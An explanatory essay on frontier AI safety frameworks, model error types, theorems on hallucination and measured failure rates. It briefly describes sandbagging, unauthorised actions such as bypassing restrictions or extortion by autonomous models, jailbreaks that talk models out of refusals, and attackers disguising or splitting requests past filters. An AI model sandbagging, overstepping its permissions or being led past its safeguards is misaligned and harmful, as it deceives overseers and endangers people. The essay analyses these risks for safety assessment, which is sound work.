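# Can frontier AI safety frameworks give reliable guarantees when models still make errors?

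## What do frontier safety frameworks promise, and what counts as a model error?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how dangerous its most advanced models may become before it must add protections, and what it will do if those protections are not ready. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. These are mainly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025. The titles vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but they refer to broadly the same kind of document.

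The models that these frameworks govern make errors: they state falsehoods, fail at tasks and sometimes help people they should refuse. Some of the frameworks' protections are also models, and they make errors too. How much assurance a developer can offer depends on what it has promised and which errors are relevant to that promise.

### The parts of a framework

The core of a framework is a conditional. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, uses the name "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. The primer's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. In a framework, that example would have four parts:

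- A capability threshold. The developer names in advance the level of ability that changes its obligations, in this case advice good enough to give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
- Evaluations. The developer tests new models for signs of that ability, for instance by comparing how far novices get with the model and without it.
- Safeguards. Customers may use a model above the threshold only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to strip out the model's training to refuse.
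- A decision rule. If the developer cannot provide those safeguards, it does not deploy the model, or even keep it in storage, until it can.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from aviation, banking and nuclear power to describe the same logic. Each level of danger should have a matching level of protection, both should be measurable, and there should be a reasoned explanation of why that protection is enough. The published frameworks are less complete. METR found safeguards for deployed models in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting a model's development in only eight.

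### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came in 2023 from ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy that September, with advice from ARC Evals. It modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models at level 2, described level 3 in some detail, and put off defining the higher levels because no one had yet built the systems they would apply to. It also committed to pause training or delay release if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

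Anthropic explained the need for such a policy by comparing AI models to cars. If each new car model had some chance of spontaneously acquiring a dangerous ability, such as supersonic speed, the manufacturer should at least test its cars regularly and have a plan ready in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set out four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and four grades from "low" to "critical". OpenAI would deploy a model only if it was graded "medium" or lower once protections were in place, and would continue developing it only if it was graded "high" or lower. The company called its estimates of where the upper grades began "speculative". Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which described "Critical Capability Levels",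 the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The company would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached one of these levels. All three companies have revised their policies since.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. METR counts four more companies that have joined since. The commitments are voluntary, though the European Union and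 California have since written frameworks into law.

### Four kinds of model error

A model error is any output or action that departs from the correct or authorised one. This definition covers at least four kinds of error, only some of which are mistakes in the everyday sense.

The most familiar model error is the hallucination, a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Hallucinations are mistakes because the model would have avoided them if it had better information or answered "I don't know" more readily. Deliberate deception also produces false statements, but those are not mistakes, and more knowledge would not prevent them.

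A failed task is usually a mistake too, such as when someone asks a model to fix a program and gets back code that crashes. The exception is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability, for example to conceal a dangerous capability during a test. A sandbagged failure looks the same as a mistake in the test results.

Safeguards can also make errors. A filter may pass a request for help with a nerve agent, or a model may answer the request when it should have refused. The answer itself may contain no errors, and the safeguard's failure is dangerous because the chemistry may be correct.

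The last kind is the unauthorised action, in which a model with access to a computer system does something that nobody permitted, such as deleting records or bypassing a restriction to finish a job. This can be a slip, where the model misread the limits of its instructions, or competent work towards an objective that its operators did not approve. The most serious cases appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties and includes under "loss of control" any autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The category therefore covers conduct that is not a mistake by any definition, such as successful extortion.

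These differences matter because a remedy for one kind of error can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Greater competence reduces false statements and failed tasks, but it does not in itself stop a model from giving correct answers to the wrong people, and it makes an unauthorised action more likely to succeed.

Safety frameworks can rate a model as less dangerous because it is unreliable. Anthropic's first policy kept a model at level 2 if it could supply information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". OpenAI's governance framework has a tier for models that give novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, and its example of such help is information that is accurate, detailed and good enough for successful troubleshooting. A developer that cuts its model's hallucination rate could therefore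 push the model over a threshold.

### Why hallucination falls outside the frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks deliberately cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic limited its 2023 policy to large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation and the building of "robust and reliable systems" to other work. OpenAI's first framework was similarly limited and listed hallucination among the problems the company was addressing elsewhere. At least one later document has a lower threshold. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, though an error such as an invented footnote still falls far below that level. A few frameworks are broader, such as Cohere's, which covers insecure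 code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

There is a decent argument for the boundary. Aviation and other hazardous industries became safe largely by studying their accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that this may not be possible where the first accident could be irreversible or global, as with an engineered pathogen, so precautions have to be in place before any accident happens. Hallucinations, by contrast, are frequent, most do limited damage, and developers can learn from them and correct them as they go.

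Even so, ordinary error gets back in by three routes.

One is high-stakes use, where a false statement that would only waste a student's afternoon could do great damage if it reached the controls of a power grid or chemical plant unchecked. It is doubtful that a framework would cover this. The four risk categories in OpenAI's governance framework are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and an ordinary mistake in a control room doesn't clearly fit any of them. The phrase "single incident" narrows the coverage further. If a model gave the same wrong drug dose in a thousand hospitals and one patient died in each, the total would be far above the threshold of 50 deaths, but a company could reasonably count them as a thousand incidents, each far below it.

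Model errors can also occur in the safeguards, because some safeguards are themselves models. Anthropic was already using a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to spot harmful requests and answers in 2023. OpenAI lists classifiers among the tools it uses to monitor models after launch. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes the model its own safeguard, but the Carnegie Endowment primer describes how users could "jailbreak" the models of 2024, talking them out of their restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue. A developer could stop harmful requests from getting through by training the model to refuse nearly everything, but then it would have no product. A useful model's safeguards have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

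Model errors can also weaken the evidence a framework relies on, and this effect is the easiest to overlook. A developer tests a model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold, and failure on a dangerous-capability task suggests that it has not. But the model may have failed because the testers wrote a poor prompt, because a software tool broke, or because it was sandbagging. Each of these makes a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem by treating the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw the capability out. The company also says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the possibility out, even without direct evidence. This caution is sensible, but a developer still has to judge what would count as ruling it out.

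### Three things "guarantee" can mean

A developer might offer three quite different assurances under the one word "guarantee".

A framework might promise to follow a procedure, and the frameworks mostly contain promises of this kind. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2023 not to deploy a level 3 model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the system, had found no risk of catastrophe. An outsider with enough access could check whether the company kept that promise. But the company could keep it and still release a dangerous model if the experts missed a weakness that an attacker later found. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text has a similar gap. Signatories are to proceed only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, so an honest but wrong assessment satisfies the commitment.

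A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often errors occur that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. For example, a developer might report with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests. This kind of guarantee covers the system's behavior, while the procedural promise covers only the company's conduct. The bound depends on future requests resembling those in the test, and attackers look for requests that differ from them.

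A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, within a model of its environment. One could try to prove that an access-control program never releases an AI model's weights without approval from two employees. The proof would hold without exception under its assumptions, but it would not stop someone from getting the weights by bribing both employees.

Much confusion comes from mistaking one of these for another, typically a promise about procedure for a claim about outcomes. Anthropic was fairly clear about the difference at the start, writing in its 2023 policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which the higher levels might one day require, was "generally not possible today".

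### Residual risk

Developers are supposed to decide whether to go ahead by judging residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) aims to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which implies that some risk will remain. Residual risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and both depend on the whole system in which the model works, not just on the model's failure rate.

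Suppose an office lets a model tidy its shared files, and the model deletes the wrong folder in one job out of every hundred. The model is plainly an unreliable component, but the office copies every folder each night to a store that the model has no permission to alter. A wrong deletion then loses at most a day's work, provided somebody notices before the copies expire, and most offices would accept that. If the model could also alter the backup store, few offices would accept the arrangement, because a wrong deletion could be permanent even though the failure rate would still be one job in a hundred.

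So a fallible component does not by itself make a system unsafe, and hallucination in models does not settle whether a framework can work. But the backup helps only because it lets the office undo the error. Most of the harms that frameworks address cannot be undone. Nobody can take back weapons advice once a competent malicious user has read it, or recover every copy of stolen model weights. Protection against such harms has to work beforehand, so the remaining risk depends heavily on how often it fails.

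## Can hallucinations and other errors be eliminated?

The remaining risk would be much easier to judge if developers could build models that made no errors. Several groups of computer scientists have published theorems on whether that is possible. The theorems are narrower than the slogan often used to sum them up, "hallucination is inevitable". Each applies only to a certain kind of model and question, and most still allow a model to avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

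### Facts that appear only once

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would lead models to state falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection were true.

Their result covers arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. That 572 is less than 120,523 is not an arbitrary fact, because a model can work it out without having seen those two numbers compared. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. For a language model, calibration means roughly that it produces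 each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in its training text.

A calibrated model therefore has to produce some statements about facts it has never seen, because ordinary language is full of them. How many depends on the "missing mass", the chance that the next statement from the same source contains a fact that the training data lacked. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, that estimates the missing mass as the share of statements in the training data that appear exactly once. This works because a statement removed at random from the data can stand in for a new one, and the remaining data lacks it only if it appeared once.

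Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. About the same share of a calibrated model's own birthday statements will concern such people, and the model has to guess each date. Only one of 365 possible dates is right, and no pattern helps predict it, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

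The exact bound subtracts corrections from the 20%. In Kalai and Vempala's original version, one correction was 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82%, which exceeds the 20%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their theorem works best where the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the facts, as with lunches. A later version by Kalai and other colleagues reduced this correction to 2/364, about half a percentage point. With 100 million statements, a further allowance for sampling error subtracts about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model would still get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

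The theorem does not explain some of the most notorious hallucinations. Training data mention most country capitals many times, so the theorem's lower bound on errors about capitals is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But authors and publishers also advertise their books and articles in many places, and models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for such errors, and that a different architecture or training method might remove them. They also warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Training after pretraining (post-training) reduces hallucination and makes the model less calibrated, so the theorem's assumption of calibration no longer holds.

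### Why writing is harder than checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended this work to models that receive questions and may abstain, and to other kinds of errors, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors work or worked at OpenAI. An earlier version circulated as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

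Their main step connects writing to a simpler task, which is to look at a piece of text and decide whether it is valid. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Build a test that is half valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It assigns a probability to every text, so one can label a text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

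err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong when used as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For a single unknown birthday there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so this term is about 0.5%.
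- δ measures miscalibration at one point. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the texts above the cutoff and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

If a model gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is 1%, at least 20% − 0.5% − 1% = 18.5% of what it writes about birthdays will be wrong.

The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. The classifier wrongly accepts every error above the cutoff. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, so it appears at least twice as often in the model's output as in the test. Below the cutoff, the classifier wrongly rejects every valid text. A calibrated model produces texts from this region about as often as they occur in the training distribution, where they are all valid. But the model gives each valid text here a probability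 of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the region's probability falls on errors.

The theorem guarantees errors only if δ, which measures miscalibration, is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model gives all its probability to a phrase that is only a small part of real language, which makes δ large enough for the bound to fall to zero or below.

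A model can do badly on the validity test for different reasons. Birthdays follow no pattern, so even a better model can't work out the missing ones. Other errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based on only the previous two. Whether the sentence starts "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A model that uses more of the sentence easily avoids this mistake. The bound therefore gives the minimum error for a particular model, and a better model may have a much lower minimum.

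### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination but has not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues partly blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

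Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct marks for errors. Suppose the examiner wants the model to answer only when its probability of being right is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − 3(1−p) = 4p − 3 if it answers, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 0.75. The table shows the expected score from answering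 at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Any penalty for wrong answers above about a twelfth of a point would reverse the order of the two models on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5-mini would score −46 per hundred questions and o4-mini −210, so both would do worse than a model that refused every question. The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions did not mention a penalty.

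Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes its own scoring rule. Evaluators could then ask for a best guess on one question and caution on another, and check whether the model adjusts. They tested the idea on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard appeared harmful because it cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, although the model's score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model was told always to guess and picked the better of its two answers.

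This is decent evidence that benchmarks discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that new benchmarks would bring hallucination down to any particular level. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. A model that answered only when it was likely enough to be right would not have scored below zero, so these models were overconfident even after being told the rule. Telling a model to answer only when it is 90% sure does not ensure that 90% of its answers will be right.

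### Infinitely many errors, at negligible probability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different method. They imagine a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f, and define hallucination as any failure to reproduce f. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

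We can list all the models in some class, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and list all possible inputs. We can then define a function f, which gives the correct answer to each input, so that the correct answer to input 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each input must also differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. No choice of architecture, training data or prompt avoids this, because the resulting model is already on the list.

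The weakness of the proof is that it constructs f specifically to make the models fail. It shows that such a function exists, not that the function describes birthdays, chemistry or anything else people ask about. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator, which is reliable at addition even though there are many functions it doesn't compute. Xu and colleagues try to connect the proof to real questions by treating their formal world as part of the real one, which is not very convincing. They do name some real tasks that are too long for existing models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50, there are more than a quadrillion strings, but replying that the list is too long would be a perfectly good answer.

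Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, similarly objects to counting "I don't know" as an error. He also points out that real models accept only inputs of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and a large enough training set could in principle contain them all.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and even strengthen the diagonal argument, but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can still have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 21 onwards wrong will fail on infinitely many questions, but users will ask one of them only about once in a million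 requests.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method exists whose hallucination probability falls below any chosen level, given enough data. The method memorises every question and answer from training, repeats the stored answer when the same question comes up, and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, almost every question that users ask will already be stored. The amount needed is enormous, because there are more than 10^28 possible 20-character questions using only lower-case letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose that anyone build this. They argue that real models hallucinate because of their data or algorithm, and that the diagonal argument does not explain these errors.

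That seems right, but their theorem is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. It assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Without some information about how long users' questions tend to be, the developer also can't tell in advance how much data is enough. The second assumption is more troubling for frontier safety frameworks, because attackers don't choose questions at random and may deliberately find a one-in-a-million failure.

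### The price of saying something new

The rote memoriser avoids errors by only repeating its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this is the only way to avoid them entirely. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and prove that an innovative model almost certainly gives some probability to false ones. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones, because there are far more of them. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones. Giving up calibration does not help, and neither does more data if the model is still innovative.

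The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can get new sums right. The framework also leaves out feedback on whether a statement is true, which Das and Srivastava suggest might reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

Other researchers study how much a model must give up to stay correct. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, build on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a collection known to the player. It reveals the strings one at a time, and after each one the player must produce a valid string not yet shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection, one whose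 members could be put in a numbered list, some algorithm eventually stops making errors for good. The proof gives no general limit on when the last error occurs, but the result is still surprising because the player may never be able to identify the language.

The player can win by playing safe, producing valid strings that may make up only a vanishing fraction of the language. Researchers call the fraction covered "breadth". Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers at least half of the language for any countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first. For less forgiving versions of the problem, Kalai and colleagues describe a harsher trade-off in their 2025 preprint: for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid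 output.

Panigrahi and colleagues allowed the player to keep making errors indefinitely, as long as they stay below a certain rate. They found that for any error rate above zero, there is a collection of languages on which a player can achieve that rate but no lower one. For any such rate and any breadth up to one half, there is a collection on which a player can achieve both but cannot improve either, even by giving up the other entirely. So a player cannot always reduce its errors by accepting less breadth. In some collections, the adversary can keep any given player from ever producing a valid string.

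The new results establish that a non-zero error rate can be unavoidable in some problems, but they don't show that everyday language is one of them, so they don't set a minimum hallucination rate for ChatGPT. The hierarchy of error rates requires collections of languages too large to put in a numbered list. The languages that computer programs can recognise fit in such a list because the programs themselves do, so the older, more favourable theorem applies to them.

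### What abstention can and cannot fix

The slogan is false if taken literally, and several of the researchers behind these theorems agree. Xu and colleagues, despite their title, concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge such as a database. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of its researchers' work, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. These two claims are consistent, since a model could answer 80% of questions correctly, decline the rest and never state a falsehood.

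It is difficult for a model to decline the right questions. A general-purpose model is useful largely because it answers questions nobody has asked it before. In Bowen Xu's example, a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1, and "I don't know" would be a silly reply. The model has to generalise to answer new questions, and to abstain well it has to judge when its generalisations are safe. That judgement is itself a generalisation and can be wrong. The theorems don't establish how often such errors must occur in a real model after post-training. But they give no reason to expect none from a model that answers freely across an open range of subjects, and a framework should not rely on there being none.

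Restricting a system's inputs and permitted outputs reduces how much it has to guess. For example, a program that accepts a country's name from a fixed menu and returns its capital from a table can be free of errors, so long as the table is correct and up to date and the software works. The lower bounds do not apply to this program because it never innovates and has no one-off facts to guess at. Letting users type questions in their own words brings back some of the risk, since the program must then decide whether "the capital of Georgia" means Tbilisi or Atlanta.

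A safety filter does not belong in the same category, even though it has only one job. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons covers a narrow subject, but attackers can phrase their requests in any language, split them into innocent-looking pieces or disguise them as fiction. Bowen Xu similarly argues that training a second model to catch the first one's hallucinations only moves the problem, because the detector will also meet cases unlike its training data.

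The theorems also do not cover a model that gives correct answers to people who should not have them, since accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would count as valid in Kalai and colleagues' test. A filter also has no neutral option equivalent to answering "I don't know", because it must either pass a doubtful request or block it.

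## How often do current models still fail?

The theorems don't give a failure rate for any real model, so developers and outside testers have to measure it. Their published rates range from below 0.01% to above 90%. These rates come from different models and different tests, and they are percentages of different totals.

### False statements

One independent test is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model may decline any question. Its score, called the index, is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

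Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined to answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model, and an index of 20. These scores imply that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered another 6%. Its hallucination rate was therefore 86% (37/43), even though fewer than half of its answers were false.

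The table compares GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy in September. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and the index. The other figures are calculated from those two and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 67% |
| Wrong | 37% | 24% |
| Declined or partly answered | 6% | 9% |
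| "Hallucination rate": wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 86% | 73% |
| Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 39% | 26% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, while the last row is closer to what a user experiences. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the hundredth would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The lowest hallucination rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

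Scores on this test have risen quickly. When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score was 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led. Some of this progress came from models answering more questions correctly, with little change in how often they guess when they lack the answer. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) put the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models at 28% and GPT-5's at more than three times that, so GPT-5.5 guessed about as readily as GPT-5 had.

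Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may fail less often. It scored 54 in November 2026 on a new version of the test, so the score is not comparable with the earlier ones. A model that answered 54% of the questions correctly and declined the rest would get the same score, so the 54 alone does not establish the conclusion in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) that even the best models are far from reliable. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports how often the model hallucinated. If that figure is right and the definition has not changed, the model was right on about 56% of questions, wrong on 2%, and declined or partly answered the other 42%. That would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from a minor news site and deserves some caution.

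Developers' own tests use other denominators, such as the number of claims or responses. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which Aigazine summarised, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims will contain an error about 6% of the time.

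Some announcements leave out the error rate. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. That could mean the rate fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model, describes "substantially fewer" errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, made. OpenAI also warns that error rates on such a sample will be much higher than in ordinary use. Because users flagged these conversations for older models' mistakes, a new model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, could still look better on them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained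 in *Fortune* (2026) that the card does not always explain its tests properly.

Newer versions are not always more accurate. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures than the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model.

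### Finishing a task, and finishing it every time

For longer work, METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given probability, based on how long a skilled person would need. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

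Few people would accept an 80% success rate from a safeguard. METR estimates its horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, and the same curve gives estimates for higher success rates. Making tasks about five times shorter raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, and on this kind of curve each further fivefold cut multiplies the odds by four again. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% after a little over three such cuts, on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, since failures on very short tasks are rare and a few faulty tests could account for many of them. But it suggests that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success could have a much shorter one at the reliability that safety work usually needs.

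The 80% figure could also describe two different situations. A model might always complete four tasks out of five and always fail the fifth, or it might complete every task four times in five. Telling them apart requires running the same task repeatedly. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, on a test of quantitative questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California Medicaid spent on medical transport. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

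That figure alone puts the model's average accuracy on a single attempt between 62.5% and 91%. It is 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and the others wrong, and 91% if every question was equally hard and the attempts were independent, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. Running the model several times and comparing the answers will expose most failures if they are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the answers will then agree.

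### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because they offer many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

To finish correctly 99% of the time, the model would need a success rate per step of

0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999, or 99.99%.

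So the model may make only one error in 10,000 steps, a hundred times fewer than before.

The 37% figure assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a model that misunderstands its instructions may get most of the steps wrong. With the same average error rate per step, the model could complete 99% of tasks if all the errors fell in the other 1%, or none if every task contained exactly one error. An average of 99% per step is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 99%.

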